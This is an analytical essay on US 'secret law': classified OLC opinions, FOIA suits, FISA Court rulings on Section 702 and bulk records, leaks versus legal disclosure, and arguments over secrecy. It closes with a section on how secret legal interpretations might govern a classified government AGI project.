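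Intelligence officials argue that a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations and stop agents from following up on hunches and new leads, for which they often lack probable cause. Wyden and other supporters of a warrant would make exceptions for emergencies. Locke Step adds that at 7,413 queries a year, or about 20 a day, warrants would not overwhelm the courts. Those figures come from the same incomplete count as the FBI's compliance rate. If filter searches are queries, as the judge reportedly held, a warrant rule would cover more searches than the published total suggests, and Congress cannot say publicly how many.

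In November supporters of renewal were trying to attach Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that members would then be unable to vote separately on requiring a warrant. Himes, who favors renewal, urged Republicans to act before the new Congress met, because a Democratic House and Senate would pass "a very different 702." A vote before January would probably come before the public could read the March ruling. By December 4 Congress had not restored the statute.

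Senator John Cornyn and Adam Klein, who directs a national security center at the University of Texas, argue that waiting is risky because the government might not get new court orders before March 17. Goitein disagrees, saying that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones remain in force until the court rules. If she is right, the program could continue past March under a ruling that the government has not published.

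## Attempts to make secret interpretations public

EPIC's lawsuit over the March 2026 ruling is the latest of many attempts to get a secret interpretation published. Most earlier suits were FOIA cases against OLC. Since 2015, a separate law has required the government to publish important FISA Court rulings. Both routes have produced documents, often years late, but some of the opinions requesters most wanted remain secret.

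### The FBI's 2010 opinion on phone records

The FBI can demand phone records with a national security letter without a judge's approval, but an official must certify that the records are connected to an authorized national security investigation. In some cases between 2003 and 2006, agents skipped the certification and sent phone companies "exigent letters" instead. The Justice Department's inspector general reported this in 2007 and then began a second investigation.

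After the FBI read a draft of the inspector general's second report, its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, asked OLC for advice. On January 8, 2010, OLC concluded that in certain circumstances the Electronic Communications Privacy Act did not stop phone companies from voluntarily giving the FBI some call records, even without legal process or an emergency. The inspector general published his report that month, with the legal basis blacked out, and warned that the OLC opinion created "a significant gap in FBI accountability and oversight." The FBI said that it had never relied on this authority and did not intend to.

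The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the opinion in February 2011, and the Justice Department refused ten days later. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in January 2014 in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Justice* (Edwards, 2014). The court accepted that FOIA does not let an agency develop a body of secret law, but held that the requested opinion was not the FBI's working law because the FBI had not adopted it.

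The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the FBI had adopted the opinion, because the inspector general's report discussed it and Caproni had testified about it to a House subcommittee. Edwards rejected both points because the inspector general did not speak for the FBI and Caproni had only answered questions from members of Congress. She had also testified that the opinion played no part in the FBI's use of exigent letters. Edwards added that an agency has to adopt an opinion's reasoning, not just reach the same conclusion.

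The FBI's promise not to use the opinion was the government's strongest fact, but the promise was limited. In its brief, the government said the FBI had declined to rely on the opinion "for the time being." If the bureau later changed its mind, it would not have to tell the public.

The court let the government withhold the whole opinion as internal advice, so the ruling did not depend on national security. The government had claimed that only certain paragraphs were classified, and the court never decided whether those paragraphs deserved protection. Later in 2014, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In another suit, the Justice Department (2017) cited the ruling as support for a general rule that OLC's advice is ordinarily privileged unless the government has waived the privilege.

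### Why agencies avoid citing their legal advice

Agencies have lost similar cases when their officials had cited the legal advice to people outside the agency. In a 2005 case, the Second Circuit ordered the release of an OLC memo that the Attorney General and his staff had used to assure state and local officials that a new policy was legal. In a 2012 case, the US Agency for International Development lost its privilege for an OLC memo on which groups had to pledge to oppose sex trafficking, because one of its officials had told Congress that he was "simply following" OLC's advice.

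A judge also ordered the government to release parts of John Durham's reports on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, because Attorney General Holder had cited them at length to explain why he was not bringing charges (Savage 2017, *Partial victory in FOIA case for Durham torture investigation memos*).

Agencies therefore have a reason to follow an OLC opinion without mentioning it. Suppose two agencies receive the same opinion and start the same program. The first tells Congress that the program is lawful for the reasons OLC gave, and a court may order it to release the opinion. The second says only that it believes the program is lawful, and it may be able to keep the opinion secret. Paul Colborn, the OLC lawyer who handled FOIA requests before Ryan Watzel, wrote under oath in another case that an agency may explain the legal basis for its actions and keep the advice it received secret if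 it does not refer to that advice (*Declaration of Paul P. Colborn*, 2016).

He argued that the rule helps the public, because officials would explain less if they lost their privilege each time they explained something. That is probably true of some officials. But the rule also gives officials a reason to leave out where a legal position came from, and readers then cannot compare the public version with the one they follow in practice.

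The incentive has limits, because an agency may need to cite an opinion to reassure the people carrying out a program, or members of Congress who doubt that it is legal. In the boat-strikes case, generals and Justice Department officials cited the memo often enough for Engelmayer to find that the Defense Department had adopted it.

### The 2003 memo on commercial service agreements

John Yoo also wrote a memo for an unnamed agency on "common commercial service agreements." The government has disclosed little beyond that phrase and the memo's length, 19 pages. The memo's date is uncertain. Colborn dated it March 30, 2003, in a sworn declaration. The ACLU, which sued for the memo in 2015, dated it May 2003 and kept that date in a brief it filed after reading his declaration (ACLU, 2016).

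Senator Wyden began complaining about the memo in late 2010, according to Emptywheel's *In 2010, DOJ Was Stalling Gang of Four Member Silvestre Reyes*. In a letter to Attorney General Loretta Lynch, reproduced in his office's *Wyden Urges AG Lynch to Comply With ACLU Request for Secret Memo* (2016), he called it "inconsistent with the public's understanding of the law" and asked her to withdraw and publish it. He wanted anyone with an agreement affected by the memo to be able to decide whether to change it, which suggests that the memo affects the terms of ordinary contracts, though it is unclear which contracts or how. The ACLU linked the memo to Bush's wiretapping program and a 2015 cybersecurity law, and guessed that it concerned companies that share information with the government.

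A judge in Washington had already read the memo in private. In October 2008 he ordered the government to show him ten OLC opinions, including this one, and in 2014 he ruled in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. United States Department of Justice* that the government could withhold all of them. He accepted a line-by-line review by Steven Bradbury, who had signed the CIA interrogation memos of 2005, as showing that no meaningful part could be released separately.

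In the ACLU's own suit, the government again argued that the memo was advice that no agency had adopted. Wyden wrote to Lynch that "a key assertion" in its brief was inaccurate and seemed central to its legal argument. He explained the error in a classified attachment, which the ACLU's lawyers could not read. Emptywheel's *DOJ Confirms One or More Agencies Acted Consistent with John Yoo's Crummy* (2016) interpreted the government's reply as an admission that at least one agency had acted in line with the memo. If Wyden's correction was about whether an agency had used the memo, it concerned the central question in the case, but only the government could see the evidence and the ACLU had to argue without it.

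### A general duty to publish OLC opinions

Suing for one opinion at a time works only if somebody knows that it exists. FOIA also has a "reading room" provision, which requires agencies to publish certain records without waiting for a request. These include final opinions in the cases an agency decides, and interpretations that it has adopted. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group represented by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sued in 2016 to make OLC publish all its formal opinions under this provision. After the judge dismissed that claim, the group narrowed its request to opinions that:

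- settle legal disputes between agencies
- concern the rights of private individuals
- tell an agency what the law requires it to do

In 2024 a trial judge ruled for the group on OLC opinions that resolve disputes between agencies. When two agencies disagree about the law, each sends OLC a written argument. OLC weighs the arguments as a neutral decision-maker, and its answer serves as a precedent. The judge thought this process was very much like deciding a case.

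The D.C. appeals court reversed her on October 17, 2025, in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* (Pan and Rao, 2025), and ruled against the group on all three kinds of opinion. Judge Florence Pan, writing for the court, held that OLC does not decide cases, because its opinions give advice about future conduct and "do not 'order anybody to do anything.'" Judge Neomi Rao found Pan's analysis persuasive but would have dismissed the suit because the group had not shown that it suffered any particular harm.

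The group's best argument was that an agency adopts an OLC opinion in advance, because OLC issues the opinion only after the agency has agreed in writing to follow it. Pan answered that advice does not become an agency's law when the agency asks for it, "even if the agency is supposed to follow the advice." That depends on what the agency does with the advice afterwards. She cited the example of a 1989 opinion that let the Environmental Protection Agency choose among three interpretations of a statute.

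That reasoning fits opinions that permit an agency to act, but it is less convincing for opinions on what the law requires an agency to do. An agency that has already promised to obey has no decision left to make once it learns that it must act. Pan treated this as another version of the argument about adoption in advance.

Under the court's ruling, an OLC opinion can still be subject to disclosure if an agency adopts it through its conduct, even if no official mentions it in public. Pan cited an earlier case in which the tax authorities had turned their lawyers' advice into working law by giving it to staff as a guide. But a requester now has to show, for each opinion, that an agency has acted on advice the requester has not read. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the suit, *Campaign for Accountability v. DOJ*, as concluded.

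The institute's other lawsuits have had more success with older records. They produced hundreds of OLC opinions that the government had never published, some from the 1950s. The institute's reading room, *OLC Opinions*, listed 2,214 opinions in March 2026, including those OLC published itself. Researchers now have far more of the office's advice to President Nixon than of its advice on current surveillance.

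### The FISA Court's rulings

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every FISA Court ruling that contains a significant interpretation of the law and to publish as much of it as practicable, or a summary if national security requires it. A FOIA requester has to know that a ruling exists and prove that an agency adopted it, but the 2015 act requires neither. However, the government decides which rulings are significant, and the act had no deadline until Congress added one of 180 days in 2024.

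By Goitein's figures, the government had by 2016 released at most about two in five of the significant rulings from the decade to mid-2013. Waiting times have since become much shorter, although the progress has not been steady:

| Ruling | Issued | Published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet metadata | July 2004 | November 2013 | More than 9 years |
| Wiretapping of al-Qaeda's communications | January 2007 | December 2014 | Almost 8 years |
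| FBI searches under Section 702 | October 2018 | October 2019 | About a year |
| Section 702 procedures and the FBI's filter | March 2025 | September 2025 | About 6 months |
| Section 702 filters at several agencies | March 2026 | Not by December 4, 2026 | More than 8 months |

The 2015 act also created the panel of outside lawyers, who have security clearances and can argue against the government. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint one of them or explain why doing so would not be appropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this rule to the yearly review of Section 702.

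The lawyers have sometimes changed the outcome. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data violated the statute because the FBI did not keep separate records of its searches for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and in 2019 the Court of Review upheld his decision on that point. The court might have ruled differently if it had heard only from the government. But the lawyers advise the court and are not parties, so they cannot appeal when they lose, and they cannot publish what they have read.

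In 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, the ACLU asked the FISA Court to release its opinions on bulk collection, arguing that the First Amendment gives the public a right of access to them. The Supreme Court has recognized such a right for criminal trials and some related hearings, based on whether a proceeding has traditionally been open and whether openness helps it work well. Tradition favors the government if the question is about the FISA Court, which has always met in secret, but it favors the ACLU if the question is about judges' written interpretations of statutes, which courts normally publish.

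No higher court has chosen between those two descriptions. In 2020 the Court of Review held that it had no power to hear the claim. The ACLU, the Knight First Amendment Institute and a Yale Law School clinic asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and it refused in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, objecting that under the government's theory no court, not even the Supreme Court, could decide whether the right existed. The refusal did not settle the constitutional question, so someone could raise it again, but there is now no obvious court to hear it.

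### Proposals for new rules

The bills that failed in 2008 and 2009 would have required the Attorney General to tell Congress when the Justice Department concluded that a statute did not bind the executive branch. A 2002 law already makes the department report a policy of not enforcing a statute it considers unconstitutional. The bills would also have covered interpretations like Yoo's, which had the same practical effect without formally declaring FISA unconstitutional.

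The objection to forced reporting is that it would expose confidential advice and discourage agencies from asking for it. This objection is weaker against notifying Congress than against publication, because congressional committees already handle classified documents. A better criticism is that the reporting requirement would miss many important opinions. It would probably have covered Yoo's wiretapping memo, but not the FISA Court's interpretation of "relevant," which did not involve the president's powers.

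Congress can also have trouble getting opinions that contain no secrets. The Federation of American Scientists described a 2001 OLC memo on military trials for terrorism suspects that was never classified. Senator Patrick Leahy asked the White House for it in June 2004. By the time the memo was released, the Supreme Court had decided *Hamdan*, and an OLC official told Senator Feingold that the case had affected the memo's conclusions.

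A public index of secret law, which Goitein recommended in 2016, would be a more modest change. *Titles of 13 New "Secret Laws" Revealed*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), calls for a complete list of the titles, authors and dates of OLC's final opinions. POGO notes that the Pentagon's inspector general already publishes basic information about all its reports, including the classified ones. It also argues that the list should be mandatory because the one it obtained from OLC through FOIA was incomplete. At least 41 opinions on the office's website were missing from that list, though three of them may have been there under redacted titles. An official explained that the lists were for internal tracking and that OLC did not intend them to be perfect.

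Titles can be informative. The list the Justice Department (2023) released includes an entry for June 25, 1998, on the constitutional issues raised by keeping secret the tools law enforcement uses to recover encrypted text. A lawyer defending someone prosecuted on the basis of decrypted messages would know from that title what to ask for.

The government objects for the same reason. In the case about Yoo's 2003 memo, Colborn argued that the existence of a memo on a particular subject is confidential because it reveals that a client asked about that subject. He also refused to name the agency. A title such as "Surveillance in Berlin" could reveal something useful to a foreign government. An index could use vaguer titles in such cases. OLC's 2021 settlement, which produced titles of classified opinions going back to 1974, is evidence that most of the list can be public.

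Other proposals would limit how long the government could keep an interpretation secret. Goitein recommended a fixed term after which officials would have to justify further secrecy. A five-year limit, for example, would have made Yoo's memo public in November 2006, while the wiretapping program was still running, and Kollar-Kotelly's opinion on internet metadata public in July 2009, before Congress voted to renew the Patriot Act.

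Intelligence officials would object that both programs were still active on those dates. They could address this with redactions or a renewal, but they would have to justify the secrecy again. Without a limit, secrecy can last for decades. In *The New York Times Company v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2017), the court let the department withhold a 1984 OLC memo on proposed NSA surveillance as confidential legal advice.

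Wyden's bill of 2026, S. 4740, concentrates on surveillance. According to PRIA's *A bill to amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, the bill would:

- require publication of the March 2026 ruling, with redactions, within 14 days of becoming law
- make the government publish, within 180 days, rulings that interpret the law or involve sensitive investigations, and any that the court's outside lawyers nominate
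- require yearly figures on requests for sensitive searches, including how many officials denied
- require agencies to estimate how often they search for Americans in data collected outside FISA

Letting outside lawyers nominate rulings would be the most useful addition, because officials would no longer be the only ones deciding which rulings matter. The figures on denials would fill the gap that Wyden complained about in the FBI's records. But the government has already missed one 180-day deadline, and PRIA's summary mentions no penalty for missing another. At the end of June 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had not moved beyond introduction. It would have extended Section 702 only to July 17, which has since passed.

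### Whether law or a leak came first

The table below covers the main cases from 2001 to 2026. "Law" means an official disclosure that resulted from a statute, a court or an official investigation. "Leak" means the press first reported the program or interpretation from unauthorized sources.

| Secret interpretation | What first exposed it | Law or leak | When the government published the text |
|---|---|---|---|
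| Warrantless wiretapping | New York Times, December 2005 | Leak | March 2011, heavily redacted, and more fully in 2018 |
| CIA interrogation | Washington Post, June 2004 | Leak | April 2009 for the classified memos |
| Bulk phone records | Guardian, June 2013 | Leak | September 2013 |
| Killing of Anwar al-Awlaki | Press reports, spring 2010 | Leak | June 2014, redacted, after a court ruling |
| Boat strikes | Unnamed sources, and members of Congress who read the memo, 2025 | Mostly leak | Not by early December 2026 |
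| FBI access to phone records | Inspector general's report, January 2010 | Law | Withheld, with court approval in 2014 |
| Commercial service agreements | List of withheld records in a FOIA suit, 2007 | Law, but only its existence | Withheld, with court approval in 2014 |
| FBI's filter under Section 702 | Court opinion published in September 2025 | Law | September 2025, redacted |
| Filters at several agencies | New York Times, April 2026 | Leak | Not by December 4, 2026 |

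Disclosure began with a leak in six of the nine cases. The 2025 opinion, to which a deadline applied, was the only case in which the law brought out both the existence of an interpretation and its text without a leak. FOIA requests were more effective after the press had reported that the government was wiretapping without warrants or planning to kill a citizen, because requesters then knew what to ask for and officials had to make public statements that a court could later hold against them.

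The Section 215 case shows how little FOIA can do before that point. In 2011, two years before Snowden's disclosure, the ACLU sued the FBI for records on how the government was using the provision. The suit was still pending when the Guardian published the Verizon order. In 2015, the court in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* let the government withhold the documents still in dispute.

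Leaks have serious disadvantages as a way of learning the law. Only the leaker and the reporters weigh the harm in advance, and Snowden copied far more than the documents about Americans' phone records. He has faced espionage charges since 2013, and few officials who notice a doubtful legal interpretation will take that risk. Leaks also tend to reveal the program rather than the legal argument for it, as the leaked Verizon order did.

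## What the cases share, where they differ, and the case for secrecy

The government has now published, at least in part, most of the legal reasoning behind the programs of 2001 to 2015, so readers can compare the cases. The two killing memos have separate rows in the table below. "Time in secret" is the period from the date of the interpretation to the government's release of its text.

| Case | Public words | Secret interpretation | Author | Who could read it | Time in secret | How it surfaced | What happened later |
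|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping, 2001 | FISA is the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance | FISA does not stop the president from wiretapping without a court order | John Yoo, OLC | A few officials, not including the head of OLC | More than 9 years | New York Times, 2005 | OLC replaced the memo in 2004. Congress authorized similar surveillance in 2007 and 2008 |
| CIA interrogation, 2002 | Torture means "severe" pain or suffering | Only pain like that of organ failure counts, and waterboarding is legal | Jay Bybee and Yoo, OLC | Senior lawyers at the CIA, White House and Justice Department | Almost 7 years for the classified letter | Washington Post, 2004 | OLC withdrew the memos in 2004 and 2009. Congress banned cruel treatment in 2005 |
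| Phone records, 2006 | Records "relevant to an authorized investigation" | Nearly every American's phone records are relevant | FISA Court judges, at the Justice Department's request | The court and the agencies. Members of Congress could read a summary | More than 7 years | Guardian, 2013 | The Second Circuit rejected it and Congress banned bulk collection, both in 2015 |
| Anwar al-Awlaki, 2010 | Killing an American abroad is murder if "unlawful" | Killing an American who leads an enemy force is lawful | David Barron, OLC | The agencies and, later, some members of Congress | Almost 4 years | Press reports, 2010 | The Second Circuit ordered its release. No court decided whether the killing was lawful |
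| Boat strikes, 2025 | Murder is a crime, and no statute authorizes force against drug cartels | Reportedly, the country is at war with the cartels | Reportedly T. Elliot Gaiser, OLC | Senior officials and some members of Congress | 15 months so far | Unnamed sources and members of Congress, 2025 | A judge found that the Defense Department treats it as its law, but it is still secret |
| Section 702 filters, reported in 2026 | Agents must justify a "query" about an American | Narrowing search results to one American is not a query | Unknown. The Justice Department reportedly approved it | Unknown. Congress could read the court's ruling on it | More than 8 months so far for the ruling | New York Times, 2026 | The FISA Court reportedly rejected it, and the government reportedly appealed |

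### How officials claim legality and avoid scrutiny

In most of these cases, officials gave an ordinary word in the statute a meaning that few readers would guess. "Severe" pain was read to mean pain like that of organ failure, and "relevant" came to cover phone records collected in bulk. Yoo's wiretapping memo is the main exception, because he argued that FISA did not bind the president. By 2007, though, the wiretapping program also relied on a new meaning of "facility".

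Some secret interpretations would surprise nobody. Manes cites an FBI rule that its letters demanding "toll billing records" cover cell phones as well as landlines. But the statute authorizing these letters also mentions "electronic communication transactional records," and the public learned only through a lawsuit that the FBI took this phrase to include data that can reveal a cell phone's location.

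A surprising interpretation also misdirects public debate. Civil liberties groups lobbied hard to limit Section 215 when it came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, but they mostly feared that the FBI would use it to obtain library records. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said after the leak that people might "uncharitably think of us as lacking in imagination."

Inside the government, nobody had the job of arguing the other side. Renan (2020), a law professor who once worked at OLC, argues that legal review within the executive branch is one of the tools presidents govern with and has never been an outside check on them. The FISA Court was independent, but on phone records it heard only from the government. After the leak, outside lawyers quickly raised a point that the court had apparently never considered. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about GPS tracking,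 five Supreme Court justices had joined opinions suggesting that collecting a lot of data about a person might raise constitutional problems even if collecting a little does not. That undercuts Eagan's reasoning that if one customer has no privacy right in phone records, millions have none.

A few legislators usually know about the secret interpretations, but they cannot discuss them in public debate. In December 2012 the Senate rejected, 37 to 54, an amendment on publishing significant FISA Court opinions, whose supporters could describe the problem only through vague hypotheticals. Congress passed a similar requirement in 2015, after the Snowden leak. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the Patriot Act's original sponsors, said he would not have voted to renew the law in 2011 had he known how the government was using it. Either chamber can vote to publish classified information, but neither appears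 ever to have done so.

Officials then assure the public that the program is lawful and that judges and Congress oversee it. These assurances are often accurate in a narrow sense. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, wrote that "all Members were offered briefings on the FISC's interpretation" of Section 215. emptywheel objected that nobody had told the House members who took office in 2011. Kris may still be literally right, because the House committee said it had offered briefings.

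Finally, the opinion protects the people who rely on it, so an officer with doubts has less reason to pursue them. All of this can happen without a conspiracy or even bad faith, because each person can point to someone else who checked the law. A phone company or a CIA interrogator had no practical way to find out how well it had been checked.

### Judges, memos and later corrections

Federal judges approved the phone records program, but not Yoo's wiretapping memo or the interrogation memos. Judges also imposed rules that the executive branch had not volunteered, and Walton tightened those rules when the NSA broke them. However, the court's approval was harder to undo than a memo. A new head of OLC can withdraw an opinion within months, as Goldsmith did, but 14 judges renewed the phone records order without explaining why the statute allowed it.

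A court also controls only the requests that come before it. In a 2008 report that Manes cites, the Justice Department's inspector general said the FISA Court had twice refused Section 215 applications because of free speech concerns. The FBI continued the investigation with national security letters, which need no judge's approval.

Executive branch lawyers who corrected their colleagues changed the reasoning more than the results. Goldsmith stopped one part of the wiretapping program for a few months and found a better argument for the rest. Levin rejected Bybee's definition of torture but not his conclusions about particular techniques. Goitein considers Goldsmith's withdrawal of the torture memos unprecedented, which suggests that much depended on his appointment. The CIA program ended only after the country elected a new president.

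Programs were usually limited when someone other than the original author examined the legal claim. Vinson rejected the "facilities" argument that another judge had accepted three months earlier. In later disputes under Section 702, a company refused an order, the court's outside lawyers objected to the FBI's search rules, and Justice Department overseers reported the FBI's filter. The government lost before Vinson and in the company's case, and each time it asked Congress for a broader statute and got it. In those two cases the secret court worked roughly as its defenders say it should, although the voters who could follow the debate in Congress did not know what the judges had decided.

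Once programs became public, Congress accepted some and rejected others. It adopted and broadened the wiretapping program, and Manes argues that this is the usual result. In 2006, for example, the Supreme Court struck down the military commissions that President Bush had created on his own authority, and Congress soon authorized them by statute. Torture and the bulk collection of phone records are the exceptions. Goitein adds an older exception from October 1983, when the public learned that a secret Reagan directive provided for lie detector tests in leak investigations and required former officials to submit their writings for review. Congress quickly blocked both provisions.

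The killing memos fit neither pattern. Judges have ruled on whether the government must publish them but not on whether the killings were lawful.

### Candid advice, sources and methods, and substitutes for the public

Defenders of secret law mostly argue that a government that sometimes has to act in secret should still follow written rules. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks accepts that public reasons are almost always better, but compares secret reasons with no reasons at all. Officials who have to write down their reasons write for the people who will carry out the decision, allies, later administrations, and an imagined public that might one day read them. She argues that this improves decisions and restrains the people making them.

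Goldsmith's review supports Deeks. He could identify the flaws in Yoo's wiretapping memo because Yoo had put his reasoning in writing, and spoken assurances would have left him much less to refute. But Deeks also expects officials to reason more casually when they are confident that nobody will read their work for years, and Yoo had good reason to expect that. A president can also drop a requirement to give reasons. Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes against terrorists required officials to explain why they needed to kill anyone other than a high-value target. Hegseth's order for the boat strikes reportedly did not even require the military to identify the people on board.

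The government usually argues in court that publication would discourage agencies from asking for legal advice and lawyers from giving it candidly. Some officials also told Goitein that OLC was writing fewer formal opinions because of FOIA requests, so a duty to publish might lead lawyers to give more of their advice orally. She answers that agencies want opinions for protection, and would keep asking for written ones if officials could rely only on written advice.

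The interrogation case supports her argument, since the CIA wanted protection badly enough to ask the Criminal Division for a promise not to prosecute. Manes adds that a rule officials already follow is the result of deliberation, and that the government can redact the options it rejected. The need for candor is a good reason to protect drafts and rejected advice, but a poor reason to hide a rule the agency applies. Goitein's remedy would still be hard to enforce, because OLC already gives most of its advice orally or by email.

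Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing the law would reveal the operation. According to Kris, intelligence agencies long believed that the interpretation of Section 215 was too closely tied to operational facts to release safely. Their concern was reasonable, because the government could not have explained that "relevant" covers everyone's phone records without revealing that it collected them. Goitein replies that the same reasoning would have justified hiding FISA and the criminal wiretap laws, which tell every spy and criminal that the government may be listening. She notes that officials kept praising surveillance under Section 702 after its general rules became public. Their praise shows that a program can survive exposure, but not that it works as well as before.

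Manes's distinction between general and detailed rules is more useful. The government can say whose messages it may collect without saying how it collects them. For years it refused to release its rules for handling Americans' messages that the NSA had picked up while watching foreigners. The Guardian published them in 2013, and the government then released them with some redactions.

Officials also disagree about what is dangerous to publish. The official who ran classification policy from 2002 to 2007 testified that classifying the 2003 torture memo showed "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" the rules, as Feingold quoted in his Los Angeles Times article. In April 2009, as a court deadline approached in an ACLU lawsuit, the CIA opposed releasing the 2005 interrogation memos while the Director of National Intelligence favored it, Common Dreams (2009) reported.

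The dispute over who counts as a communications provider best supports the government's case for secrecy. Naming the service at issue might have shown foreign targets what to avoid, so the government withheld the name and published the rulings. The al-Awlaki opinion also came out with redactions. In both cases the danger justified redacting parts of the document, but not withholding all of it. Goitein accepts that a few opinions may make no sense without the details of a current operation, and would let the government withhold most of their contents until the operation ends.

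Cleared judges and members of Congress are supposed to represent the public. Deeks calls them imperfect stand-ins, partly because judges may care most about whether an action is legal, while the public may care more about whether it is right. In these cases the judges did better than the intelligence committees, because judges ruling in secret sometimes refused the government, while the committees received briefings on wiretapping and phone records for years without stopping either program.

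### Objections to secret law itself

Some philosophers object to secret law even when it does no visible damage. Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute rulers, still insisted that they publish and explain their laws. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kant with Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who thought an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done secretly.

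A policy passes Kant's test if it could survive publicity, so even a secret policy might pass. Congress's adoption of the wiretapping program suggests that parts of it would have passed. But the officials who want the policy have to apply the test themselves. Deeks thinks that imagining the public's reaction restrains them a little, while Manes thinks an imagined public is a poor substitute for a real one, and Yoo's memos are evidence for Manes's view.

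Manes also discusses the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's argument that a well-meaning public might destroy laws that serve its own interest. The record gives this argument little support, since voters and Congress have kept most of the powers they learned about. Congress did end a phone records program, but the privacy board had found that it had almost no benefit.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller considered a secret rule a failure to make law at all. He thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read them, because nobody can criticize unpublished laws or check that officials obey them. Yet he allowed for exceptions, and according to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, his example was secret research on a new weapon, which suggests a short emergency and a law that does not regulate citizens' behavior. The wiretapping program began in an emergency but ran for more than five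 years, and it affected people far outside the government.

One defense of secrecy is that rules binding only officials need be known only to officials. Goitein answers that limits on the government are also rights of the people it governs. Manes describes a Stanford graduate student who was put on the No-Fly List because an FBI agent misunderstood a form. The rules for the list were secret, and the mistake came to light only after a trial, eight years after she sued. Human Rights Watch raises a related problem for defendants. If prosecutors say that no evidence "derives from" surveillance but secretly interpret that phrase narrowly, neither the defendant nor the judge can tell how far to trust the assurance.

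Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a more unusual argument, which Goitein quotes at length. He argues that law tells the members of a society what they collectively stand for. In 2003 an American who knew that torture was a federal crime was wrong about what her government permitted. She could neither support the real policy nor object to it, even if she was in no danger of being interrogated herself. Kutz's argument does not depend on whether the policy worked, so evidence about results cannot refute it, but it will not persuade someone who judges governments only by results.

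The law professor Heidi Kitrosser makes the constitutional version of this argument, that officials may sometimes carry out the law in secret, but only under laws that the public knows. She infers this from the Constitution's provisions for an open legislature. Courts have not adopted her rule, and they have rejected challenges to secret intelligence budgets even though the Constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of its spending.

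Manes prefers to judge each secret law separately, by asking:

- how much it affects people outside the government
- how far it departs from what a reader of the public law would expect
- how much detail the government has disclosed
- how long the secrecy will last
- how many people know, and whether they are spread across the branches of government

By these tests, Yoo's wiretapping memo was about as bad as secret law gets. The boat memo does better on the last test, because members of Congress have read it and the strikes are public knowledge, but it governs who may be killed. The Biden administration's secret limits on who counts as a communications provider look much more benign, because they narrow a public statute. Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* describes Rudesill as accepting some secret law but wanting the government to control it more deliberately.

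### The interpretations nobody has seen

The comparisons here depend on interpretations that became known, which are probably not typical. Leakers and reporters choose what will shock people, so a dull opinion, like Manes's example about cell phones, is unlikely to make the news. Many OLC opinions that remain classified may be just as dull. Legal refusals are also hard to see because if OLC tells an agency that a plan is illegal and the agency drops it, there is no program to leak. Both effects make secret law look worse than it is on average.

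Disclosed opinions can also understate how broad the secret interpretations are. The Second Circuit released Barron's opinion on al-Awlaki in 2014, but in a separate ruling the next year it let the government withhold a March 2002 memo on the ban on assassination. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the transcript of a closed hearing described the 2002 memo as a "far broader interpretation." In that case the public got to read only the narrower claim. An interpretation known only to a few loyal officials may never become public.

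The table also omits whole categories of secret law, such as secret international agreements. Goitein found that the United States made 807 of these between 2004 and 2014, 42 percent of all its international agreements in that period. The cases show that stretched interpretations can last for years in both the executive branch and the FISA Court, but not how often this happens.

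## How secret law could apply to a classified AGI project

An AGI project would be a government-run or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Congress has passed no statute to govern such a project, so officials would have to rely on laws written for munitions, nuclear weapons and spying, and would need lawyers to interpret how those laws apply. If the project were classified, the lawyers' interpretations would probably be classified too.

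### What exists in December 2026

Proposals for a single national AGI project are public. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies.

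Supporters of a single AGI project argue that it could protect AI models from foreign theft better than several companies can, and that it would stop those companies from racing each other. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposed the idea, largely because it would concentrate power. A single classified project would also concentrate legal advice, because it would probably follow one OLC opinion about what a statute allows, while several companies with different lawyers might disagree.

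The Trump administration has acted mostly in public so far. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build the Genesis Mission, a shared AI platform for scientific research. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a type of directive that presidents have usually kept secret. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memo aims to speed up the military and intelligence agencies' use of advanced AI and to guard leading models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

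On October 4 Trump announced on social media that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force." Its stated task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The other named members run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering branch. Clayton is also one of the two officials responsible for releasing the overdue surveillance ruling of March 2026.

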